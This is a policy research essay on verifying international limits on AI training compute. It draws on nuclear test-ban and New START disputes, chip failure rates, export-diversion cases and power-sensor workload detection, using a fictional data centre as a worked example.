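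The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reasonably stressed that a charge of violation rested on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away. American officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. That range is wide for a legal limit, and it supported the conclusion that the United States could not be sure whether the Soviet Union had complied. Officials went further. Asked in 1988 to explain the charge, the head of the arms control agency told Congress that a violation was likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which treated an inability to confirm compliance as evidence of cheating.

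The same year, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch the Americans demonstrate their preferred instrument, a cable buried near the bomb that tracks the shock wave. It measured the American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The State Department said the explosion complied with the limit, and an American ambassador said that neither side had a problem with it. American officials evidently accepted measurement error more readily when the test was their own.

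The dispute faded without a definite answer. In 1990 the US government stopped using the word "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested breaches. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, a former deputy head of the American negotiating team, writes that experts eventually accepted the lower British estimates of Soviet yields as more accurate. He still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons, or how often the United States did by accident. The two countries had agreed in 1974 to exchange data on past tests, including their yields, which would have exposed the bias early. But the exchange depended on ratification, which critics opposed because of doubts the data would have reduced.

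### Error margins for AI training

EU regulators have already set a margin of error for estimates of training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. Guidelines issued in July by the European Commission (2025) let providers estimate training compute either by tracking the use of their chips or by working out the number of operations from the model's design. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), reports that either estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

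That margin suits a rule that sorts models into two groups, but it would be very loose as a treaty tolerance. At the fictional site, 30 per cent of one quarter's declared total is 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or seventy runs at the ceiling of 10^24. The margin also matters near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 could really have used 1.04 × 10^25. A treaty could cover such cases by requiring a report for any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 upward, since a lower estimate would stay under the threshold even if the true figure were 30 per cent higher.

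Outsiders usually know much less than the provider does. In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 22 per cent of frontier AI chips are not traced to an owning company. This share is a gap in coverage rather than an error margin, so it has no standard deviation. A verifier that treated it as a tolerance would agree in advance to overlook several million chips.

Developers sometimes correct outsiders about a single model. After the writer Ethan Mollick published an article about new models in 2025, Anthropic got in touch to say that its Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

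One correction does not establish that outside estimates are usually too high. If they were, and a verifier relied on them, an honest developer would seem to be under-declaring, much as Soviet tests seemed too large. Averaging the estimates for many models would not remove the error, because most of them would be wrong in the same direction. With disclosed figures for even a few models, researchers could correct their methods, just as seismologists could have used a few Soviet tests of known yield. The verifier would have to be able to check those figures, because a company or state with something to hide would also want others to believe that outside estimates were too high.

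### Cheating inside the tolerance

One objection to any tolerance is that a cheater will stay inside it. Greenpeace made this argument in *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) about a larger Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which would produce up to 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. It said the IAEA would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year, enough for several weapons. This worry is plausible, because at 1 per cent uncertainty, one sigma on a year's output is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA also warns that where measurements are poor or a plant handles very large quantities, the chance of detecting a diversion hidden in the material unaccounted for (MUF) is low.

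Defenders of the test ban replied that a cheater can neither control random error nor know beforehand which way it will go. Van der Vink and Paine note that a 200-kiloton test might measure 150, but might equally well measure 250. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 or below. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that the risk of detection grows with each further test above the limit. At the fictional site, an operator that hid 5 × 10^25 FLOP every quarter would escape a two-sigma alarm 56 per cent of the time in one quarter but, if errors are independent, only about 10 per cent of the time in four quarters running. The cumulative test on the yearly total is even more likely to catch the operator, as the 96 per cent figure above shows. The IAEA runs such a test on MUF and also checks for trends.

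The cumulative test is slow to catch an operator that hides only a small amount of compute each quarter. If the operator hid 10^25 FLOP a quarter instead of 5 × 10^25, the test would take about twenty years to reach a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

Bias adds to the problem because a cheater may be able to learn it. The operator knows how much its chips computed. If the verifier reports its estimate after every inspection, as the IAEA reports its results to states, the operator can calculate the verifier's error. After a few quarters it would know whether the verifier tends to underestimate, and by how much, and could hide roughly that amount with little risk. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise accepts that a country might exploit a systematic error in its favour. A verifier could withhold its exact estimates, but then an honest state would find it harder to explain a gap.

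Better instruments help reduce both random error and bias. Combining several methods reduces the random error if their errors are independent. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that two seismic methods, each accurate to a factor of two, together achieve a factor of 1.6, and three achieve 1.5. Calibrating the test site with explosions of known yield would remove much of the bias, and at the Nevada site, which American scientists knew well, seismic methods had reached a factor of 1.3. For the fictional site, combining three methods with 10 per cent uncertainty each would raise the chance of catching 5 × 10^25 hidden FLOP in one quarter from 44 to about 85 per cent, provided their errors were independent. Estimates from electricity and network traffic would share an error if both relied on the same guess about utilisation.

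A single small run is hard to catch, whether by measuring more precisely or by collecting data for longer. The Nixon and Ford administrations could tolerate a factor-of-two uncertainty partly because one unnoticed test above 150 kilotons would have brought little military advantage, while a long series of them would have been detected. But someone cheating on a compute limit might want only one forbidden training run. Daley points out that detecting a run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning, so a test that needs four quarters of data may reveal the violation too late.

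How serious this is depends on the treaty's ceiling. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at the fictional site would trip a two-sigma alarm 96 per cent of the time within the quarter. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is 0.04 sigma and would hardly change the odds of an alarm. Catching it nine times in ten would require the operator's and verifier's figures together to be accurate to about 0.13 per cent, some ninety times better than in the example. I can see no realistic way to get that accuracy from electricity meters. With a ceiling that low, comparing totals could still reveal large and sustained cheating, but the verifier would have to check individual jobs to find a single forbidden run.

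## Miscounted chips and failed hardware

Chips are discrete items and much easier to count than operations, so the book and physical inventories should agree exactly, but even an honest operator with 100,000 chips would struggle to achieve this. Suppose inspectors visit the fictional data centre, which has declared 100,000 chips, and find 98,700 in its halls. The operator says that 700 of the missing 1,300 have failed, 350 are spares at another address and 180 have gone to another site. It has no explanation for the last 70. How much of this the inspectors can confirm depends mostly on records the site made before anyone asked about the missing chips.

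### How an honest count goes wrong

Operators and inspectors may mean different things by "chip". A die is one piece of silicon, a package is the sealed unit that holds one or more dies, and a card is the board that carries the package. Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI250X each have two dies in one package, and software lists the MI250X's dies as two separate GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator). A hall with 50,000 such packages could appear in the books as 100,000 chips. Inspectors would probably recognise this error quickly, because one figure is exactly double the other. They could confirm it by checking the manufacturer's parts list and opening one server.

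A total in H100-equivalents does not show how many chips there are. In one smuggling case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), about 80,000 chips were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, because many were faster than an H100. The register needs to list each chip's model and serial number.

A software count can miss chips that are still in their racks if a GPU loses contact with its server, which engineers call falling off the bus. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs in Delta, an American supercomputer where staff had to reset the GPU or reboot the server to clear this error. In large clusters at the Chinese company ByteDance, detached GPUs made up 2 per cent of faults, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The best evidence is the chip itself. An inspector can read the serial number off the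 hardware and check whether the GPU reappears after a reboot.

Spare chips are another common cause of discrepancies. One failed chip can stop a large training job, so operators keep replacements ready. The team that trained the open model *LLM360 K2* (2025) on 60 servers held four more in reserve, or nearly 7 per cent. Cui and colleagues project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity. The fictional site's 350 spares are only 0.35 per cent of its chips, so having that many is not suspicious. But if the register places all 100,000 chips in the halls and 350 of them are in a warehouse across town, the operator has declared the wrong location for chips it does own. Inspectors can check by visiting the warehouse, ideally on the same day, and reading the 350 serial numbers.

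Chips in transit or away for repair are harder to check because they are at no declared site. One way to locate a chip remotely is to time its replies to servers in known places, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that this reveals little while chips are in shipping or storage. The evidence is then mostly paperwork. For a repair, inspectors would want the work order and the repairer's receipt, both with serial numbers. For a transfer, they would want the shipping papers and the receiving site's own scan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a registry that operators update with the new owner and location whenever chips change hands. The 180 transferred chips should also raise the receiving site's count by 180. If that site's records add up without them, at least one of the two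 registers is wrong.

Even an accurate register may not match the inspectors' count, because they usually arrive on a different day from the one it covers. If the register lists the chips held on 31 March and the count takes place on 12 April, inspectors have to add the chips that arrived in between and subtract those that left. They can do this with a dated gate log, provided the guards filled it in at the time.

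A serial number can appear twice in a register because a clerk scanned a pallet twice or because two machines carry the same number. A double scan repeats every number on the pallet, so sorting the register will reveal the mistake. Two real machines with the same number are more worrying, because someone may have copied a label onto a replacement part or forged it. Wccftech reports that Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check customers, partly over concern that Chinese buyers had forged server serial numbers. Inspectors who find a duplicate should switch on both machines and compare the identities stored in the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 and some other chips hold a private key, a secret number that a chip can use to sign a message and identify itself. They doubt that existing chips could protect the key from a capable state,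 but moving a key to another chip is still harder than moving a label.

### How often chips fail

Published failure rates differ more than tenfold, largely because they count different events. The best-known figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in GPU memory caused 72. (Meta's table gives the 148 as 30.1 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, when it is 35 per cent of 419. Careful organisations make this kind of slip too.)

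Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* uses these figures to estimate a yearly failure rate of about 9 per cent. GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, equal to 1.34 per cent of the number of chips, and a year contains almost seven such periods.

But an interruption does not always mean that a chip has to be removed. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that engineers can fix by restarting the job on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting was enough for 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. A reset also leaves the chip in its rack, so the share of failures that remove a chip is lower than the share that restarting cannot fix.

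Counting every unexpected interruption as a failure roughly doubles the rate. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or 17.5 per cent a year. The Llama 3 job's 419 interruptions give almost exactly the same rate, although software bugs and broken network cables caused some of them.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Meta staff, gives more recent figures. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Slightly under a third involved the GPU's memory, computing parts or heat sensors. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.3 per cent of chips a year. This overstates the number of bad machines, because 37 of the interruptions, from numerical errors and corrupted data, came from only seven servers. The paper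 also estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the smaller job's overall interruption rate per chip. A verifier therefore could not take a single rate from Meta's data and apply it elsewhere.

Rates of permanent failure seem to be lower. The best long-run record is from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The blogger Goedecke points out that over 95 per cent of its best-cooled GPUs survived three years, so fewer than 1.7 per cent failed each year on average. But *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 GPUs out of 19,319 that at some point dropped off the bus or had a serious memory error, and both faults were more common in the top cages, where the air was warmer. Titan's GPUs were much older designs than today's, and newer ones may be less reliable.

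At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Those rates are for hardware in general, not just chips.

### Testing the 700 failed chips

The number of chips out of service at any moment depends on how often they fail and how long a repair takes. With a yearly failure rate of 9 per cent and 30-day repairs, the fictional site should be missing

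100,000 × 0.09 × 30 / 365 ≈ 740 chips.

If chips fail independently, chance alone would move this number by about 27 (the square root of 740) in either direction, so the operator's 700 is about what the formula predicts. The table repeats the calculation with the other rates. Its last column gives the average repair time that would put exactly 700 chips out of service.

| Events counted | Source | Yearly rate | Chips out at once, 30-day repairs | Repair time that fits 700 |
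|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent failures, best-cooled GPUs | Goedecke | below 1.7% | below 140 | over 150 days |
| Interruptions from GPU faults, 2026 | Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 270 | 77 days |
| Interruptions from GPUs and their memory, 2024 | Shilov | 9% | 740 | 28 days |
| All unexpected interruptions | Epoch AI | 17.5% | 1,440 | 15 days |
| Hardware failures of all kinds | *ReviveMoE* | 24–60% | 2,000–4,900 | 4–11 days |

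The close match at 9 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because that rate measures interruptions, while the operator claims that chips have left the building. An operator that could choose its own rate could explain almost any shortfall. At 17.5 per cent, for example, repairs would account for more than the entire shortfall of 1,300.

The site's own history is a better guide. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) mentions that Meta tracks a hardware-swap rate for its fleets, which is how often staff physically replace equipment, and a verifier could ask for the same figure. Repairs on this scale would also leave many records. At 9 per cent, about 25 chips leave the halls every day and about 25 repaired or replacement chips arrive. Over a 90-day reporting period, there would be roughly 2,200 removals and about as many arrivals. An operator that wanted to invent a repair backlog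 of 700 would have to forge records of most of those movements too, and the repairer's records would have to match. If 700 chips are away and hardly any have been returned, the site probably doesn't have a repair backlog.

The discrepancy may also be innocent. If the chips have failed permanently and the operator has not replaced them, 700 could build up in about five months at a failure rate of 1.7 per cent a year. In that case the operator should be able to show where they are.

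Inspectors can also check individual chips. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) describes how researchers used inventory runs and failure logs to extract the serial number, location, type of failure and lifespan of each GPU in Titan. A similar record would show when a missing chip last appeared in an inventory and what went wrong. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) links repair tickets at ByteDance to sensor readings from the GPUs, which can contain signs of trouble before a fault. A chip with a repair ticket and a month of worsening readings has probably failed. Some chips fail suddenly, so a lack of warning signs is weak evidence that a chip didn't fail. Raw error messages are a poor measure of how many faults occurred, because a single fault can produce a burst of them. Cui and colleagues therefore merged identical messages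 from the same GPU that arrived within five seconds of each other.

Suppose the inspectors find all the spares and transferred chips by serial number. Of the 700 failed chips, they locate 640 in a storeroom or at the repairer. The operator says it threw away the other 60 and kept no proof. The failure rate makes that believable, but it does not show what happened to any particular chip. That leaves 1,170 chips confirmed and 130 unresolved, including the original 70 and the 60 with an explanation that nobody can check. Whether so few chips matter is a question of materiality, for which financial auditors have developed rules.

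### What should happen to dead chips

A chip reported as failed could be a working chip on its way to a secret site. At 30 per cent utilisation, 700 working chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in 55 days. The fictional site would report about 9,000 failures a year at the 9 per cent rate. If it also reported 1,000 working chips as failed, those chips could do the same run in 39 days. Some faulty chips would be useful too, because a chip that fails too often for a job on thousands of chips may work well enough in a small cluster.

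The simplest safeguard is to keep failed chips until inspectors have seen them. Staff would record the serial number and date, then put the chip in a sealed room with a camera. Inspectors would read every serial number and test a random sample to check whether the chips were faulty. The sample could be small. If 100 of 700 supposedly dead chips still worked, a random sample of 20 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The test would have to be demanding, though, because some faults appear only occasionally.

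Permanently dead chips would eventually fill the storeroom, so the operator could destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors would first check each serial number, then make sure that the chip package itself went into the shredder, not just its card or casing. The operator would remove the chip from the register only after it was destroyed. Photographs or video would be a poor substitute for watching in person. Avellar warns that people can stage a remote inspection or use AI to fake the video feed.

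Holding failed chips for inspectors would delay repairs under warranty. For chips returned under warranty, the verifier could instead match the operator's shipping record with the manufacturer's receipt. The manufacturer would also have to report whether it repaired, replaced or scrapped each chip. A repaired chip might go to a different customer, and a replacement has a new serial number, so without that report a single return could show up as both a missing chip and an unexpected one.

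Public warranty data is far too coarse for this. Warranty Week (2026) reports that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17 per cent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 per cent in the fourth, but the number of returned chips can't be worked out from a share of revenue. Nvidia might soon have better records from a free service that monitors the health and integrity of customers' GPUs, described in Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A manufacturer's records are most useful when the inspected state cannot influence the manufacturer. Nvidia's records would be fairly independent evidence about a Chinese data centre, but China might not trust them about an American one. Likewise, the United States might not trust a Chinese manufacturer's records about chips in China.

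### When a claimed failure becomes implausible

No failure rate can serve as a universal cut-off. If the operator had said that all 1,300 missing chips had failed, the claim would require a yearly failure rate of almost 16 per cent or an average repair time of 53 days. Either is possible, but the claim would be hard to believe if the site's own swap records showed a rate of 4 per cent and its repairs usually took three weeks, because only about 230 chips would then be out of service at once. The operator might cite evidence of a higher rate from elsewhere, such as the claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years, but Shilov attributes that claim to an unnamed Google architect whose identity he could not verify.

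A burst of failures can be genuine. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that disabled a growing number of storage drives. A bug in a widely sold chip should affect other customers too, and a ruptured coolant pipe leaves damage and a repair bill. Real failures tend to cluster. *AIReSim* (2026) notes that a small proportion of servers cause most of the recurring faults. Clustering makes the total less predictable than the square-root calculation suggests, so a verifier should not accuse anyone over a modest excess. Inspectors can also check reported failures for this clustering. A list of failures spread evenly over the halls, or confined to the newest and fastest models, would deserve a closer look.

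Some evidence directly contradicts a claim that a chip has failed permanently. The chip may have run jobs for weeks after its recorded date of failure, or its serial number may turn up in working equipment elsewhere with no repair reported. One such case could be a typing error, but several would justify checking every failure the operator has claimed.

### Gaps in export enforcement

Export-control cases show how these tests work with real chips. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, so companies and officials have reason to check whether chips sold elsewhere are still there. The largest published gap involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

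Failures cannot explain a gap of 50,000 chips. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year and 30 days per repair, Megaspeed would have had about 1,000 chips out for repair at any time. Spares at 20 per cent, the top of Cui and colleagues' range, would add about 27,000. Timing might explain part of the rest, because one batch had arrived only the month before. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of press reports, an Nvidia official attributed the gap to storage. Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing, a comparison that would settle the matter. Tom's Hardware reported that the authorities in Singapore were examining whether Megaspeed had passed chips on to China, and that Nvidia had previously said it found no evidence of diversion. In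 September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, described the company as still under American scrutiny and called for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale.

In another case, people allegedly used dummy servers to make the count match. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, alleges that three men helped send servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. They allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of dummies to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. Before a government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. KEYT adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor received photographs and videos of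 the staged servers while enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

If the allegations are true, an inspector who counted boxes and read labels might have found no discrepancy. Switching on a few units at random would have exposed the dummies, because they did not work.

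## Reclassified workloads and converted clusters

Inspectors can settle most disputes about a missing chip by finding it, but it is harder to establish what a chip was used for in the past. The same accelerator can train a model one week, answer customers' questions the next and then run climate simulations, and it looks the same throughout. A state whose figures do not match can therefore offer a reclassification, which moves chips or computing work from one declared category to another. The number of chips stays the same, and perhaps the number of operations too. The new category is sometimes the correct one.

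### One job, two labels

Some AI work, such as reinforcement learning, falls between training and inference. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and a training step adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Writing those answers is the same computation as serving a customer, but its purpose is to train the model.

Suppose two honest accountants examine a reinforcement learning job of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and trains only on the best. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that working out how to adjust a model takes about twice as many operations as running it. Training on an answer requires both steps, so it takes about three times as many operations as writing the answer. Excluding the grader, about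 8 of every 11 operations in this job are therefore spent writing answers and 3 are spent training on them.

An accountant who classifies compute by the purpose of the job records 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, three times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. One who classifies it by the type of operation records about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. Unless the treaty specifies which method to use, neither has made a mistake. The two methods also give different results for other work.

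| Work | Label by type of operation | Label by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text to train another model (synthetic data) | Inference | Training |
| Testing a half-finished model | Inference | Training |
| Adapting a finished model to one customer's documents (fine-tuning) | Training | Customer service |
| Three weeks of a run that then failed | Training | Waste, since no model resulted |
| Steps repeated after a crash | Training, twice | Training, once |

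A correct label can also go out of date if the workload's output is later used as synthetic training data. If a site generates a million reports for a customer in March and a laboratory trains a model on them in September, the March entry was correct when staff made it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as models gain more from computing during inference and fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A treaty could settle many cases in advance with counting rules, for example that generating text for training counts as training. Applying that rule would still require knowing what a text was for, which often only the operator's staff and records can show.

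### Fifteen per cent of a quarter

Suppose the fictional data centre declared that 60 per cent of its chip-time over the 90 days went to training and 40 per cent to inference. The verifier adds up the approved training runs, finds that they needed only 45 per cent, and asks about the other 15 per cent. The state replies that staff filed customer work under training by mistake, and it changes the split to 45 and 55. The correction covers 32.4 million chip-hours. At the declared utilisation, that is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 35 training runs at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

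A significance test on the site's total cannot help, because the total has not changed, though perhaps it should have fallen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, explains that a chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read a prompt, while its memory speed limits how fast it can write an answer. A chip that spends most of its time writing answers may therefore do far fewer operations an hour than one that trains. If the disputed work ran at 10 per cent utilisation instead of 30, it came to only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state should have lowered its total by 2.3 × 10^25. But operators can make inference more efficient by handling many requests at once, so an unchanged total is only a reason to ask another question. The electricity meters would not settle it either, since a drop of that size is within one sigma of the verifier's estimate.

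### Logs and bills

Under Cankaya's proposal, the site would have sent the verifier digital fingerprints of its job records while the jobs were running. When the verifier asks about the 32.4 million chip-hours, the site opens the records for them, and the verifier checks those records against the fingerprints. If the January records already name a customer-facing model and list the requests it answered, someone probably made the mistake when compiling the quarterly form. If they describe training, the state has to explain why its staff got the label wrong in January and noticed only when the verifier asked. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a record since January, but the record could have been false from the start.

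Customer bills are only partly under the operator's control. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the disputed work would have earned about $65 million. Sales of that size leave invoices, bank payments and tax records, and the customers have copies. Bills are weaker evidence if the service is free or the main customer is the state. Even genuine bills may not show whether the chips were used for training. If a company rents chips to train its own model, the operator will correctly record a sale of computing services.

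The verifier can also check when the work runs. A service that people use directly should usually be busier by day than by night, while a job that processes documents in bulk can run steadily around the clock. The verifier should ask the state which kind of inference it means before showing it any usage curve, so that the answer is a prediction the verifier can test against the curve.

### What sensors reveal about past work

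Recorded sensor readings could show fairly quickly whether most of the disputed work was training. Rahman and Tajdari logged power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second from counters built into nine GPU models, over 1,404 runs. Their software correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of the readings as training or other work. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. About 3 per cent of the disputed chip-time should therefore look like training if the state is telling the truth, and nearly all of it should if the work was undisguised training.

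The same error rate is too high for finding a single forbidden run. Three per cent of 32.4 million chip-hours is about a million chip-hours, or roughly 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation. A block of correctly declared inference would therefore produce about as many false readings of training as a real training run at the ceiling would produce correct ones. The verifier could check whether the readings cluster on the same chips, because a training run usually keeps the same chips busy for hours or days. But an unusual job that was correctly declared could also produce a cluster of errors.

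Another weakness of built-in counters is that the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models new to their software. The most recognisable moment in training was the brief dip in power when the model's parameters were updated. Detection was less reliable for some kinds of deliberately disguised training.

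A probe on every GPU would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data in a cycle of about a second, and the method uses this rhythm to identify training. It detected at least 96 per cent of training that no one had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. But some honest work has a similar rhythm, including scientific programs that repeat a cycle and inference that processes documents in synchronised batches. If the state says that its 15 per cent was bulk document processing, a training-like rhythm is weak evidence against that claim.

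Reinforcement learning would be hard to classify with any of these methods. The part that generates answers is inference and looks like it, and a power reading cannot reveal what the answers were for. Failed runs pose the opposite problem. When Kimpson ran a training job that discarded every update, the model learned nothing, but the current still looked like training. A sensor can help show what operations the chips performed, but the treaty has to define how to classify them.

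#### Checking against the declared work

Kimpson also tested software that learns the electrical pattern of each permitted kind of work and flags everything else, rather than learning what training looks like. On one GPU running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

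This approach depends heavily on accurate labels, so it is hard to apply to a state that has just admitted its labels were wrong. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the software flagged all of it, although it was honest, declared work. In a separate check, using references recorded in one short session, the software flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm therefore shows only that the work differed from what the reference contains, and Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. If the state supplied a new reference after being questioned, inspectors would have to witness the recording, because a reference that included training could cause the software to miss later training without raising any alarm.

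#### How much could still be hidden

Power readings put only a loose limit on the amount of undeclared computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a power record could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. Measurements on Nvidia's A100 GPUs gave a worst-case limit of 116 per cent. It can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

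At full speed the fictional site could do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result applied there, 5.9 per cent of that would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the amount in dispute. Power readings would therefore have to be combined with evidence about particular jobs.

### Running the jobs again

Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". The rerun would be a strong test of the state's claim. If one forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP lay within the disputed 3.5 × 10^25, about 2.9 per cent of the records would be false. A verifier that divided the work into pieces of equal size and picked 103 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece. Comparing totals would probably not reveal a run that small.

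Honest pieces may fail the test because computers round numbers, although the calculation assumes that honest pieces pass and false ones fail. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters, and it can depend on how many customers' requests the chip is handling at that moment. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses. The rest of the answer may then be quite different, in which case the fingerprints don't match even though nobody cheated.

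If 1 per cent of honest pieces failed for this reason, a sample of 103 would contain at least one failure 64 per cent of the time. The verifier could run a failed piece several more times on its own machines. If those results differ from one another as much as they differ from the operator's, rounding is a likely cause. The verifier could also feed the recorded answer into the declared model and check that each word is likely under that model, which prevents one changed word from affecting all the later ones. This check also needs a tolerance, and a slightly different model might pass within it.

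Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation, but they list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an unsolved problem. Even a successful rerun shows only that the job could have produced its recorded output. The operator might have copied that output from elsewhere while the chips did something else, so the verifier still needs meter readings taken at the time.

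### Converted launchers and bombers

The United States and Russia had a long dispute over whether the United States had really changed what its hardware could do. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers for long-range nuclear weapons. A country could exclude a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer deliver such weapons. In February 2018 the United States announced that it had met the treaty's limits. TASS reported Russia's objection that the United States had met them partly by excluding 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers whose conversion Russia could not confirm. *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* gives the American total in March 2023 as exactly 800. Including the 97 disputed launchers and bombers would have raised it to 897.

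According to Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States fixed a steel cover over each launch tube and removed parts from the launcher. Russia objected that the cover would be easy to take off and kept inspectors from seeing inside, and the United States would not let inspectors verify that the parts were gone. On the bombers, the United States cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed switches, but kept the attachment points because conventional weapons use them too. Vaddi and Acton think that the United States acted in good faith, but that it would probably have raised the same objections in Russia's place.

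The United States argued that the treaty did not require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could keep inspecting the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. This argument was weakened because inspectors could not see inside the tubes. On four other submarines the United States had made the tubes shorter and narrower, and Russia accepted that those tubes could no longer launch the missiles. Russia also objected to the renaming of a few practice silos. The United States had stopped reporting them as "silo training launchers" because they could not launch a missile, and now called them "training silos", a category that did not appear in the treaty.

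Russia was still raising the issue of the conversions in 2023, the year it suspended the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. The two countries could discuss the matter in a joint commission, but no body had the power to rule on it, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Clusters could cause the same kind of dispute. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can send out answers but cannot exchange data fast enough to take part in a larger training run. An operator might convert a training hall this way and ask for lighter inspections. Like the steel cover, this conversion could be undone, in this case by staff with spare cables. Replacing the chips with ones that can only do inference, which Scher and Thiergart also mention, would be more like narrowing the tube.

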